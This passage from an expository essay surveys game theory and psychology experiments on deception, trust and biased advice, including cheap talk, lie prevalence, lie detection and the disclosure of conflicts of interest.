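These numbers depend on the assumption that all abilities are equally likely and on a particular formula for how much each side minds a wrong guess. Crawford and Sobel proved under more general assumptions that a biased sender can credibly report only which range the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but showed that the theorem is correct. Crawford and Sobel also showed that the listener does better as the two sides' interests get closer, if both sides settle on the most informative arrangement available.

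In practice, people usually have some reason not to deceive, because many people dislike doing it or fear the consequences. *Truth and Deception* (2026) analyses a case in which a speaker benefits at a constant rate from raising the listener's estimate, but suffers a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between that estimate and her own. The gap she wants is inversely proportional to the severity of the penalty, so doubling the penalty halves how much she wants to exaggerate, and she can convey more information. Repeated dealings help too, because the listener can threaten to stop listening. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) considers only threats that the two sides would not later agree to drop. With such threats, the most the listener can gain shrinks as the speaker's bias grows, but the listener still does better than by ignoring the speaker, however large the bias.

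In the theory, communication can fail even when Sally and Rayco have the same interests. Sally may as well talk nonsense if Rayco ignores whatever she says, and Rayco is right to ignore nonsense. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd for people who share a language. They think listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

### Claims against the speaker's interest

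In the example with two grades, "low" covers 30 points of ability and "high" covers 70, so Sally tells Rayco more when she calls herself low, the claim she would rather not make. Lawyers and historians have long given extra weight to such admissions, but they don't always deserve it.

Suppose the owner of the house says that the cellar floods. She says this in 57 per cent of the cases where it is true and 3 per cent of those where it is false, so she is 19 times as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false. The ratio is the same for the cleaner, who says it in 95 per cent and 5 per cent of those cases. The owner's motive makes her admissions rarer but no more reliable, so the buyer should give them the same weight as the cleaner's.

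An admission is worth more than a neutral speaker's word when the speaker needs stronger evidence before making it. Imagine a minister considering a plan that has a 30 per cent chance of failing. An adviser looks into it and finds a strong warning, a mild warning or none:

| What the adviser finds | If the plan would fail | If the plan would work |
|---|---|---|
| A strong warning | 50% | 5% |
| A mild warning | 30% | 25% |
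| No warning | 20% | 70% |

A neutral adviser opposes the plan if he finds any warning, and his opposition should raise the minister's estimate of the chance of failure from 30 per cent to 53. An adviser who is keen on the plan overlooks mild warnings and opposes it only if he finds a strong one, so his opposition should raise the estimate to 81 per cent. His support, however, should lower the estimate only to 18 per cent, whereas the neutral adviser's support should lower it to 11.

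Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, builds on a 1985 model by Calvert to argue that, in foreign policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Calvert showed that a rational decision maker may therefore do well to consult sources that share his leanings. This advantage holds only when the advice is a plain yes or no. If the neutral adviser could say how strong the warning was, the leader would learn more from him than from the biased one.

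Bad news can also be more credible when listeners don't know what the speaker wants. In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, Morgan and Stocken (2003) studied investors who cannot tell whether an analyst shares their interests or wants to push up a share price. Under certain conditions, an analyst who shares their interests can credibly report bad news about a company but never good news. An analyst trying to push up the price would also report good news, so investors cannot take it at face value from any analyst.

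A speaker may go against an apparent interest in order to be believed. Stephen Morris analysed an adviser who shares the decision maker's goals but fears looking biased. A councillor whose brother owns a building firm might think the town needs a new road and still advise against it to avoid suspicion. Anyone who trusted her advice because it went against her family's interest would be misled, since she would have given it whatever the evidence. Morris found that if such an adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

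Small concessions can earn a speaker too much trust. A car dealer who points out a scratch on the door loses very little, and his customer may then believe him about the engine. The admission is good evidence of the scratch but poor evidence about the engine, since he has as much reason as before to mislead the customer about it. Listeners can also misjudge a speaker's motive. An owner who tells a buyer that the cellar floods may be trying to put the buyer off so that she can sell the house to her cousin.

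### Allies and opponents

In politics, people often know which way a source leans. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2018), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, model a pundit who learns something about a candidate and publishes either that or an altered version, hoping to sway voters who trust him. A suspicious voter knows what the pundit is doing and tries to work out the truth.

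If the pundit is accurate a fixed share of the time and his deceptions are equally likely to take any form, the voter's belief should be a weighted average of her original opinion and what she would think if she trusted him. With the cellar's numbers, a source who is accurate 60 per cent of the time would raise belief that the cellar is dry from 30 per cent to about 65 per cent. The owner in effect speaks honestly 60 per cent of the time and otherwise calls the cellar dry whether or not it is. Her word raises that belief to only 49 per cent because all her lies favour the same answer.

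If the pundit and the voter want the same things, she can safely act as though he were telling the truth, because he has chosen his words to make her vote as they would both wish. Cohen and colleagues see this as a rational reason to choose news sources on one's own side. But shared goals give her a reason to vote as he intends, not to believe what he wrote. A government supporter who reads in a friendly newspaper that the housing policy is a triumph may vote as she should and still be wrong about how well the policy is working.

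An opponent's attack can even increase a voter's support for a candidate. When a hostile pundit criticises a candidate she likes, he may have found something bad, or he may have found something good and reported something bad instead. If she thinks such a replacement is likely enough, the attack is evidence that he found something good, and she should support the candidate more. This requires a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning that she thinks the attack is more likely against a good candidate than a bad one. Most hostile sources would presumably attack either way, which would justify ignoring them but not believing the opposite of what they say.

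Cohen and colleagues built their model to explain experiments in which moderately bad news about a candidate strengthened support among voters who already liked him. Other researchers attributed this to motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they prefer. The model shows that a perfectly rational voter could respond the same way, but it cannot show that these voters were reasoning rationally. Cohen and colleagues do not rule out emotion, and they see no particular reason to think real political debate settles into the stable patterns that game theorists study.

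A buyer also can't use Bayes' rule to find out how often owners lie. The figure of 40 per cent is invented, and Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. If owners with a motive to lie did so in only 10 per cent of cases, a buyer who assumed 40 per cent would be only 49 per cent sure of a claim when she should be 74 per cent sure, and she might turn down a house with a dry cellar.

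## Experiments on when people lie and how listeners judge them

A buyer deciding how much to trust a house owner's word needs to know how often people lie when they would gain from it and how often they lie when they wouldn't. Reid's claim that nobody lies without some temptation is hard to disprove, because a temptation can usually be found after the fact. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which situations give people a reason to lie.

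Levine (2014) describes three experiments in which he and two colleagues tested whether people lie only for a reason. In one, 66 people read about various situations and chose between an honest message and a deceptive one. In another, 66 people wrote their own replies, and the researchers judged whether these were deceptive. Some versions of each situation let the speaker get what he wanted by telling the truth, while others made the truth awkward, as it is for a guest who didn't enjoy dinner when the host asks how it was. In the remaining experiment, 126 people had a chance to cheat for money, and an interviewer then asked whether they had cheated.

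People were honest between 98.5 and 100 per cent of the time when the truth served their purpose, and lied between 60.0 and 64.3 per cent of the time when it did not. Hardly anyone lied without an apparent reason, so there was little sign of lying from hidden motives. More than a third of the people who had a reason to lie still told the truth.

The choices in the first two experiments were hypothetical, and people may imagine themselves to be more honest than they are. The cheating experiment involved real lies, but the people with something to hide had chosen to cheat, so they may have been less honest than the rest to begin with. Still, the experiments gave similar results despite their different methods, which is reassuring. If a motive swayed house owners 60 per cent of the time, rather than the 40 per cent assumed earlier, a buyer told that the cellar stays dry should be about 40 per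 cent sure of it instead of 49.

### A few people tell most of the lies

For *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues had 77 students and 70 people from the community keep diaries of their lies. The students reported about two lies a day and the community members about one. Many researchers took this to mean that nearly everyone lies nearly every day.

Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, found a similar average but a very uneven distribution. In an online survey that also covered consumer products, they asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 59.9 per cent of respondents reported no lies, and 5.3 per cent of all respondents accounted for half of the lies reported.

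A survey of a single day probably makes lying look more concentrated than it is. Someone who lies twice a week will usually report no lies, and someone who lied unusually often that day will look like a habitual liar. Serota and colleagues also reanalysed the student diaries, which covered a week, and found lying much less concentrated. All but one of the 77 students had lied at least once, and the seven most frequent liars had told 26 per cent of the lies.

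People may lie about how much they lie. Serota and Levine (2014), who found the same uneven pattern in Britain, cite research in which people's reports of their own lying correlated with other measures of it. That suggests the reports are informative, though the totals could still be too low.

The American respondents told more lies to family and friends than to strangers. Most people talk to their families more than to strangers, and the survey did not count conversations, so its results don't show whether people are more honest with strangers. A daily count of lies also doesn't show how often people lie about a particular subject, such as politics or used cars.

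### What the speaker gains and how he looks

Michaelian's evidence that people are bad at spotting lies came mostly from experiments in which judges watched strangers and knew little about what those strangers stood to gain. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) told judges what the people they were judging stood to gain.

The experimenters first created a reason to lie. Each of 32 student speakers named a favourite and a least favourite high school course, then spent 15 minutes watching a clock, which students in a pilot test had found boring. Another student then told the speaker to describe one of the two courses and claim either to like it or to dislike it, but added that one answer would be better for the experiment. Speakers who gave that answer could leave straight afterwards with full credit, while those who gave the other would have to watch the clock for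 another 15 minutes. For half the speakers, the convenient answer was a lie, such as claiming to dislike their favourite course. All 32 gave the convenient answer, so 16 lied and 16 told the truth.

Bond and colleagues filmed the instructions and the descriptions and showed them to other students, who judged whether each speaker had lied:

| What the judges saw and heard | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
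| The instructions, then the description with sound | 99% |
| The instructions alone | 97% |
| The description alone, with sound | 58% |
| The description alone, without sound | 51% |
| The instructions, then the description without sound | 76% |

Judges who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time. Judges who heard only the instructions, and so knew what the speaker would gain, did far better than judges who watched and heard the speaker. They also did better than all 292 groups in an earlier review of people judging lies from behaviour, where the best group scored 73 per cent. People can evidently work out who is likely to lie from what the speaker would gain, even when they cannot tell from the speaker's behaviour.

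The bottom row shows that, surprisingly, adding the silent film to the instructions cut judges' accuracy from 97 per cent to 76. The instructions contained all the information these judges needed, and judges who had only the film did no better than chance. The judges who had both would have scored about the same, 74 per cent, if they had relied on the instructions half the time and the film the other half.

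They called 29 per cent of the truth-tellers liars and 18 per cent of the liars truthful, so they were not giving the speakers too much credit for honesty. Bond and colleagues conclude that people find the idea of visible signs of lying so attractive that they neglect better evidence. If so, knowing about a motive may protect listeners less than it should. A buyer who knows that a dealer wants to sell the car may still trust him because he looks her in the eye, or distrust an honest dealer because he fidgets. Newspaper readers are not distracted in this way, because they cannot see the person making the claim.

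But judges who could both see and hear the speakers made almost no mistakes. Bond and colleagues suggest that these judges could check the words against the incentive, and so paid less attention to gestures. A simpler explanation may be that they did not need to think about the speaker's motive. Judges could tell lies from truths by the instructions alone, so the instructions must have revealed whether the speaker was describing a favourite course. Anyone who heard the instructor ask about a speaker's favourite course, and then heard the speaker say he disliked it, knew he was lying.

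### What lies told to order leave out

This also means that the judges who scored 97 per cent had an advantage over most listeners, because they knew both which answer would benefit the speaker and whether that answer was true. A house buyer knows only that the owner would benefit if the buyer believed the cellar was dry, whether or not it floods. The owner's motive therefore helps the buyer predict what the owner will say, but not whether it will be true. Bond and colleagues make the same point about a man on trial for murder, who has a strong motive to deny the crime whether or not he committed it. His motive makes his denial weaker evidence of innocence, but it does not show that he is lying.

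The experiment also removed most of the reasons people have for not lying. The instructor had offered the lie as an acceptable choice and said it would help the experiment. The lie harmed nobody, and nobody would punish the speaker for it. Bond and colleagues accept that incentives rarely work on everyone outside the laboratory, but they point out that many real incentives are much stronger than escaping 15 minutes of boredom. The cheating experiment is closer to ordinary life in this respect, because participants decided for themselves whether to cheat and whether to admit it.

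The speakers also could not be mistaken about which course they liked. An experiment of this kind can show how a motive affects sincerity, but it leaves out the neighbour who is guessing about the cellar and the journalist who believes her own slanted account of a housing policy. Much political falsehood may come from people who, like the journalist, believe what they are saying.

Experiments on lie detection also tend to include far more lies than ordinary conversation does, often as many lies as truths. Levine uses a formula that he and Hee Sun Park devised to show why this matters:

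overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

The judges who saw and heard only the descriptions of courses correctly judged 64.7 per cent of the truths and 52.0 per cent of the lies. Half the speakers were lying, so the judges' overall accuracy was about 58 per cent. If only one speaker in ten had lied, the same judges would have scored about 63 per cent, while a listener who believed everyone would have scored 90 per cent.

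### Belief until something triggers doubt

In truth-default theory, listeners believe what they hear until something triggers suspicion. Levine's triggers include an apparent motive to lie, a shifty manner, a warning from someone else, and a claim that contradicts itself or conflicts with what the listener already knows.

The theory has two thresholds. A trigger that crosses the lower threshold makes the listener suspicious, so she suspends judgement and looks for evidence. She concludes that the speaker is deceiving her only if the evidence crosses the higher threshold. For example, a car buyer might become suspicious when she remembers that the dealer earns a commission, but decide that he is lying only when she finds a repair bill for the accident he said never happened.

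Levine's projected motive model holds that people know others usually lie for a reason, so they imagine what a speaker might want and become more suspicious if the truth would keep the speaker from getting it. On this account, someone who reads the length of a bridge believes the figure without looking for a motive.

In *When to believe lies*, Levine tries to demonstrate this on his readers. He mentions that he wrote a book on the theory, then remarks that until that sentence most of them will not have wondered whether he really did. He adds that he has no reason to misrepresent his ideas. Readers who find this reassuring are using his lack of a motive as evidence, but only because Levine has just raised the doubt.

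An experiment by David Clare provides more systematic evidence. Participants heard true and false statements, some plausible and some not, either in conversation or in filmed interviews. When they listed their thoughts before anyone had asked them about honesty, fewer than 5 per cent mentioned considering whether the speaker was honest. Levine takes this as support for the idea that people believe others by default. But Fricker, like Sperber and colleagues, thinks people can monitor speakers without being aware of it, and a list of conscious thoughts would miss such monitoring.

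The theory does not explain lasting doubt very well. According to Levine, suspicion cannot continue indefinitely, so a listener either finds enough evidence of deception or goes back to believing. Yet someone may doubt a report about housing policy for years without looking into it or deciding that the journalist lied. She may doubt the report's accuracy rather than the journalist's honesty, but then a theory about deception can explain only part of her scepticism.

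### Confessions and denials

Listeners who judge by motive should be easy to fool when a false claim, such as a false confession, seems to only hurt the speaker. A student has an obvious reason to falsely deny cheating but no obvious reason to falsely confess to it.

Levine and two colleagues tested the projected motive model in three experiments on confessions and denials. People believed almost all the confessions but doubted denials more often. They misjudged the false confessions because they saw no reason for anyone to make one. Doubting denials can also lead to mistakes, since an innocent person who tells the truth has to deny the accusation too.

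Believing confessions is sensible in most laboratory studies of cheating, where true confessions are common and false ones uncommon. It is more dangerous in a police station, where innocent people sometimes confess, as Kassin et al. (2025) explain in a research review.

Experience with real suspects does not seem to help people recognise false confessions. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) showed students and police officers true and invented confessions by ten prison inmates. The students judged the confessions more accurately, but the police were more confident and more likely to judge an inmate guilty. The task also alerted both groups that a confession might be false. According to truth-default theory, this would not normally occur to a listener.

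### Adapting to the situation

In *ALIED* (short for "adaptive lie detector"), Street (2015) argues that listeners try to judge a statement by evidence about that statement, such as how detailed it is or what the speaker would gain by it. When this evidence is weak, he argues, they rely more on what they know about statements of that kind or about people in general, rather than on a fixed default to believe or disbelieve. For example, someone who cannot tell whether a salesman is lying may rely on her experience that salespeople often lie.

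On this view, truth bias is an informed guess. Listeners usually can't tell much from a speaker's manner about whether he is lying, and most people are honest most of the time, so a listener who has to guess will guess that the speaker is telling the truth. A listener who expects lies should guess that the speaker is lying. Street cites studies in which police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tended to judge statements false.

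He also reports an experiment in which he and Daniel Richardson asked people to judge whether speakers were lying. People who had to answer "lie" or "truth" leaned towards "truth", but those who could also answer "unsure" leaned that way less. Some of the "truth" answers seem to have been guesses by people who did not know.

Disbelief doesn't appear to take extra effort either. People who had been made suspicious and then given a demanding mental task judged about as many statements to be lies as suspicious people without the task did. This is a problem for theories on which people automatically believe everything at first and can reject it only with further thought. It is less of a problem for Levine, who can reply that the warning had already triggered suspicion and switched off the default. Street objects that the list of triggers is open-ended, so whenever somebody disbelieves a statement,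 a defender of the theory can call whatever caused the disbelief a trigger.

The two accounts should give different results when most speakers are lying and the listener expects this but has little evidence about any particular statement. If listeners still begin by believing, their accuracy should fall as the proportion of liars rises. Street predicts that accuracy will rise instead, because listeners will more often guess that a statement is a lie. He also predicts that people rely steadily more on general knowledge as the specific evidence gets weaker, but he knew of no published test of this.

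Street's own account does not easily explain the results from the silent films of speakers describing their courses. The judges had nearly perfect evidence about each statement but let the speakers' behaviour, which was worthless as evidence, interfere with it. Street replies that their accuracy was still high, so using the behaviour was not misguided. But judges who saw only the silent films scored 51 per cent, so the high accuracy must have come from the instructions. His better reply is that the account does not cover how people combine several pieces of evidence about the same statement. He suggests that a speaker's behaviour may be more noticeable than an abstract incentive.

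An experiment by Yaacov Schul and others, which Bond and colleagues describe, raises a further difficulty for Street, who expects people to rely on general information when it is reliable and their evidence about the particular case is poor. The researchers told judges that no more than a third of the events they were about to see would be deceptive, and gave them evidence that this was so. Judges would have been right at least 67 per cent of the time if they had called every event truthful. Instead, they called many events deceptive and were right less than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that their evidence about each event was poor.

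Both accounts can explain why a newspaper reader doubts a report that a housing policy has failed. On the projected motive model, she doubts it because she can imagine what the newspaper would gain from the story. On Street's account, she might doubt it merely because political reports have misled her before, and the same habit could explain a scepticism bias towards news in general. Her reaction to a report on the policy by a foreign statistician with no stake in it would help to separate these explanations. If she doubts claims because of the motives she imagines behind them, she should believe the statistician about as readily as she believes the figure for the bridge. If she has learned to distrust political claims whatever their source, she may doubt the statistician too.

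## Experiments on advice from people who stand to gain

Psychologists have long studied how a speaker's motives affect persuasion by attributing the same claim to people with different stakes in it. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people an argument about how much power prosecutors should have, and told them that it came from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal changed hardly anyone's mind when he argued for weaker prosecutors, which would have benefited him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

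In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons for discounting a speaker's claims. A speaker with a knowledge bias has a one-sided view of the facts because of his background, while one with a reporting bias knows the facts but is unwilling to state them accurately, perhaps because he wants to please his audience. Participants read a politician's speech that sided with environmentalists against a company accused of polluting a river. The speech persuaded them more if they thought he had given it to business supporters rather than to environmentalists. Those who thought he was telling his audience what it wanted to hear also judged him less sincere.

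These experiments show that people notice which claims would serve a speaker's interests. But listeners often know more, such as roughly how much an adviser will earn if they take his advice, and whether he is the sort of person who would mislead them for that amount.

### The adviser's gain and the adviser's goodwill

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out mathematically how a listener should combine a speaker's intentions and incentives. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) develops the model and tests it in two larger experiments.

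In the model, a speaker recommends something, and both he and the listener may gain or lose if she does it. He cares about a mixture of the two outcomes:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's own reward

λ (lambda) stands for the adviser's benevolence. At 0 he cares only about himself, and at 1 only about the listener. He assumes that she will tend to follow his advice, and he is more likely to give a piece of advice when he expects a larger joint reward from it.

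The listener is less naive than he assumes. She doesn't know how good the recommended option is for her, so she considers each possibility and asks how likely he would be to recommend it in that case, given what he stands to gain and how much he cares about her. She then applies Bayes' rule:

P(her reward | advice) ∝ P(advice | her reward, his reward, λ) × P(her reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If she is also unsure about his reward or his benevolence, she has to average over the possibilities for those too.

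Suppose a woman is choosing between two credit cards. She thinks the DoubleCash card is equally likely to be worth $100 more than the other card, the same, or $100 less. A stranger who knows which is true recommends DoubleCash. If he gets nothing for this, he will recommend it whenever it is better, and suppose he tosses a coin when the cards are equally good. In 300 such situations, he would recommend it 100 times when it was better and 50 times when it was the same, so the chance that it is better is 67 per cent.

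Now suppose the card company pays him a $100 bonus if she signs up, and his benevolence is 0.2. If DoubleCash is the worse card, her loss counts for $20 with him (0.2 × $100) and his bonus for $80 (0.8 × $100), so he recommends it anyway. He would recommend it in all 300 situations, and the chance that it is better falls back to 33 per cent, where it was before he spoke. For a close friend with a benevolence of 0.6, her loss would count for $60 and the bonus for only $40. He would not recommend a worse card, but he would take the bonus when the cards were equally good, so his advice would raise the chance to 50 per cent. The same arithmetic for other bonuses, and for a romantic partner, gives:

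| Bonus to the adviser | Stranger (λ = 0.2) | Close friend (λ = 0.6) | Partner (λ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 33% | 33% | 50% |

These figures are invented, and they move in steps because the advisers always pick the option they prefer. The researchers' model allows for some inconsistency in advisers' choices, so trust declines more smoothly. In their model, a stranger with no bonus is also less informative than a partner with no bonus, because the stranger cares less which card she ends up with. The stranger is like the bored museum clerk who guesses at the closing time.

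The bonus lowers the listener's confidence even though it has no connection with the quality of the card. Statisticians call this "explaining away". If the pavement is wet, it has probably rained, but someone who then sees a street-cleaning lorry go by has less reason to think so. Although the lorry doesn't make rain less likely in general, it provides another explanation for the wet pavement, just as the bonus does for the recommendation.

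### Bonuses, commissions and prescriptions

The first of the two larger experiments had 626 American participants, each of whom considered a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. Those in the credit card group imagined an adviser who said he had done a lot of research and thought DoubleCash was the best card, and who gave them a link to sign up. The adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and received a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how good each bonus would be for him, and the researchers put these ratings into the model.

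People trusted advisers less when the bonus was larger and more when the advisers seemed more benevolent. Across the 16 combinations, the average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for prescriptions. The model predicted individuals' answers less well; its predictions correlated positively with the answers of 85 per cent of participants, and the average correlation was 0.60.

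A much simpler rule, which subtracts how much the adviser stood to gain from how much he cared about the participant, predicted the ratings about as well as the full model. It explained 31.9 per cent of the variation in all the answers, compared with 31.7 per cent for the model. The model did better only at predicting how much each increase in the bonus would reduce trust. A $10 bonus reduced trust in a partner less than trust in a stranger, presumably because participants did not think a partner would mislead them for $10. The simpler rule predicts the same reduction for both.

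In the earlier experiment by Oktar and colleagues, with 77 participants, people rated a card below the neutral point when the stranger recommending it stood to earn a large bonus, meaning that his recommendation made them think it was worse than other cards. The model did not predict this, because explaining away can cancel the effect of a recommendation but cannot reverse it. Perhaps these participants thought that a company would pay $1,000 per customer only for a card that nobody would otherwise want.

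The second large experiment, with 555 participants, gave the adviser and the listener a shared interest, so that the model and the subtraction rule predicted different results. The credit card company split the bonus equally between adviser and listener. The estate agent earned high commissions on good houses whose owners had cut the price because they needed to sell quickly. The drug company paid doctors according to how successfully they had treated patients in the past. Larger payments increased trust, whereas they should have reduced it if people automatically distrust anyone who is paid for advice. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.96 in all three situations, while the subtraction rule's correlated negatively, at −0.59 for credit cards, −0.21 for houses and −0.49 for prescriptions.

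People evidently do not treat every payment as a reason for doubt. But the result is weaker evidence that they were reasoning about the adviser, because each payment also gave them information about what he was recommending. A listener who gets half of a $1,000 bonus is $500 better off with the card, no matter who recommends it or why. A high commission meant the house was being sold at a low price, and a large payment from the drug company meant the doctor was good at the job. Participants might have given the same ratings if they had read about the bonus in an advertisement. Asking another group to rate the options without any adviser would have shown how much of the increase was due to trust.

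The researchers also made the shared interest hard to miss. They explained it beforehand, corrected people who had misunderstood it, and excluded 83 who still did not understand it. In both experiments, participants saw the same advice 16 times with only the adviser and the payment changing, which must have suggested that these were what mattered. Real customers hear a recommendation once and often are not told about the bonus.

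The researchers suggest that their model could help explain political disagreement, though they have not tested this. Two voters who hear the same minister will draw different conclusions if one thinks he cares about people like her and the other thinks he is acting in his own interest. Each could be reasoning correctly from what she believes about him.

### Advisers who admit their interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied conflicts of interest, in which an adviser's personal gain conflicts with his duty to the person he is advising. Regulators often require advisers to disclose these conflicts, assuming that listeners will then allow for the bias. Cain and colleagues found that people generally don't allow for it enough.

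In a doctoral thesis with the same title, Cain describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants were students, who acted as either advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, and earned more the closer they came. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to the estimators. Some advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. For half of the groups whose advisers gained from high guesses, a notice in large bold type beneath the adviser's suggestion disclosed this interest.

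The jars held $18.16 on average. The advisers also wrote down their own private estimates, so the experimenters could see how far each of them was exaggerating:

| How the adviser earned more | Average advice | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| By an accurate guess, as the estimator knew | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| By a high guess, without the estimator's knowledge | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| By a high guess, as the estimator knew | $24.16 | More than $7 |

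Disclosure made the advice worse. The average suggestion was $4 higher when estimators knew about the conflict, so they would have had to subtract an extra $4 just to offset the increase. Cain gives two possible reasons. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they said, as Sally does with Rayco in the theory of cheap talk. Or they may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

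Even a clear warning may do little once a listener has heard a number. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people lived in the United States (281 million). More accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100. Each student first saw a suggested figure 50 per cent too high or 50 per cent too low. Some were told that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, some that it came from someone trying to push it down, and others that it was random or that its source might have had some motive. The suggested figures pulled the students' answers strongly up or down, and what they were told about the figures made no significant difference.

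Lawyers can increase a jury's award by asking for more money. In a mock trial that Cain describes, jurors who heard the plaintiff ask for between $15 million and $50 million awarded a median of $15 million, while those who heard a request for between $50 million and $150 million awarded a median of $50 million. The plaintiff's interest in a larger award was obvious, and the judge had told the jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

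Listeners may also follow advice they don't believe. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe experiments by Sunita Sah and others in which disclosing a conflict of interest made people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to take it. A patient whose doctor mentions a payment from a drug company may worry that refusing the drug would look like an accusation. People complied less when they could decide in private. An experimenter who recorded only the choices people made in front of the adviser would overestimate how much they believed the advice.

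Economists have found a different kind of excess trust in games based on the theory of cheap talk, where a sender plays Sally's part and a receiver plays Rayco's. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that messages conveyed less information as the players' interests moved apart, as the theory predicts. But senders told the truth more, and receivers relied on them more, than the theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, report that 25 years of such experiments have supported the prediction about diverging interests but given little or no support to the theory's predictions of exactly what players will say and do.

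### Right direction, wrong amount

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because a correlation cannot show whether people discount advice enough. Suppose listeners should lower their ratings by 0, 10, 20 and 30 points for four increasing bonuses, but lower them by only 0, 3, 6 and 9. Their ratings would correlate perfectly with the correct ones even though they were far too trusting. The credit card experiment could not detect this kind of error because the card was imaginary, so it had no true quality to compare the ratings with, and because the researchers adjusted three of the model's settings to fit the answers. The coin jars had a true value, so an experimenter could measure in dollars how far each estimator had been misled.

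It is also easier to tell which way a motive biases advice than by how much. An estimator who reads that her adviser earns more when she guesses high knows that she should subtract something from $24, the only figure she has. To know how much, she would need to know how tempting the adviser finds the money and how much it would trouble the adviser to mislead her.

Whether trust is excessive also depends on the standard of comparison. In the coin experiment, an estimator who trusts the adviser too much gets the value wrong and loses money. In Cai and Wang's games, receivers were more trusting and senders more honest than the theory predicts, and on average both earned about what it predicts. The receivers' trust was excessive only relative to the theory, which assumes more calculating people.

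Another explanation, from Cain and Banker, concerns experiments in which disclosure appeared to work. In one, by Koch and Schmidt, advisers knew the right answer almost exactly, and many gave figures outside the possible range. Estimators learned this before the next round, so they knew that the adviser had lied. In another, by Church and Kuang, a listener could have a dishonest adviser punished automatically. Cain and Banker argue that such clear cases are rare outside the laboratory. A doctor who takes consulting fees from a painkiller's maker and overprescribes the drug may sincerely believe that patients need it, and nobody can easily show otherwise. They say that most people think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, and so see no danger in an adviser who would never lie.

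If this is right, the model of the credit card adviser has a serious gap, because it assumes that the speaker knows what is best for the listener and decides whether to say so. It covers what Eagly calls reporting bias but not knowledge bias. A listener who follows the model will trust a devoted doctor almost completely, however much the drug company pays, because a benevolent adviser would not sacrifice a patient for money. But the company can still persuade a benevolent doctor that its drug is the best one. Participants in the prescription experiment matched the model almost perfectly, so they may have overlooked this possibility too. Cain cites research in which many people accepted that payments might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine payments influencing their own.

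People can also give advice too little weight. Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* starts from the finding that people in experiments often stick to their own answers when they would do better to listen to someone else. They had pairs of players answer the same questions one after the other, and found that competition made advice less honest and less influential. The same person might therefore trust a neutral adviser too little and a biased one too much. This would happen if she started with moderate trust in every adviser and adjusted it only part of the way towards the level each deserved.

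### When children learn to consider motives

Children begin to judge speakers by their intentions well before they can infer those intentions from what the speaker stands to gain. Even three-year-olds prefer information from a kind speaker. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009), who ran the "big liar" puppet experiment, found that children began to recognise lies at about four when they knew the speaker meant to deceive them, and improved over the next two years.

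The younger children's difficulty seems to come partly from speech itself. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was hidden. The children soon learned to look in the other hiding place when she put an arrow on the wrong one, but they kept believing her when she told them in words. This is close to the natural trust that Reid described.

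In these studies, the children either knew what the speaker was like or had already caught her saying something false. In *The Development of Cynicism* (2005), Candice Mills and Frank Keil tested whether children could judge a claim by the speaker's motive alone. According to Jarrett's *You would say that* (2005), they told stories to 60 children in groups with average ages of six, eight and ten. In one story, a boy called Michael runs a race for a prize, and the finish is too close to call. The eight- and ten-year-olds, like adults, were more inclined to believe Michael if he said he had lost than if he said he had won. The six-year-olds were more inclined to believe him if he said he had won, apparently because they assumed that a boy who wanted to win would win.

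Mills and Keil then told children that a character's claim was wrong and asked whether it was a lie, a mistake or the result of bias. Even six-year-olds tended to call a false claim a lie if it suited the speaker and a mistake if it did not. So they could use a motive to explain a claim they knew was false, though they had not used one to predict that a claim would be false. Only the oldest children, who were about 12, often chose bias. The idea that someone can be sincere and still be swayed by what he wants develops last, and if Cain and Banker are right, many adults never apply it properly.

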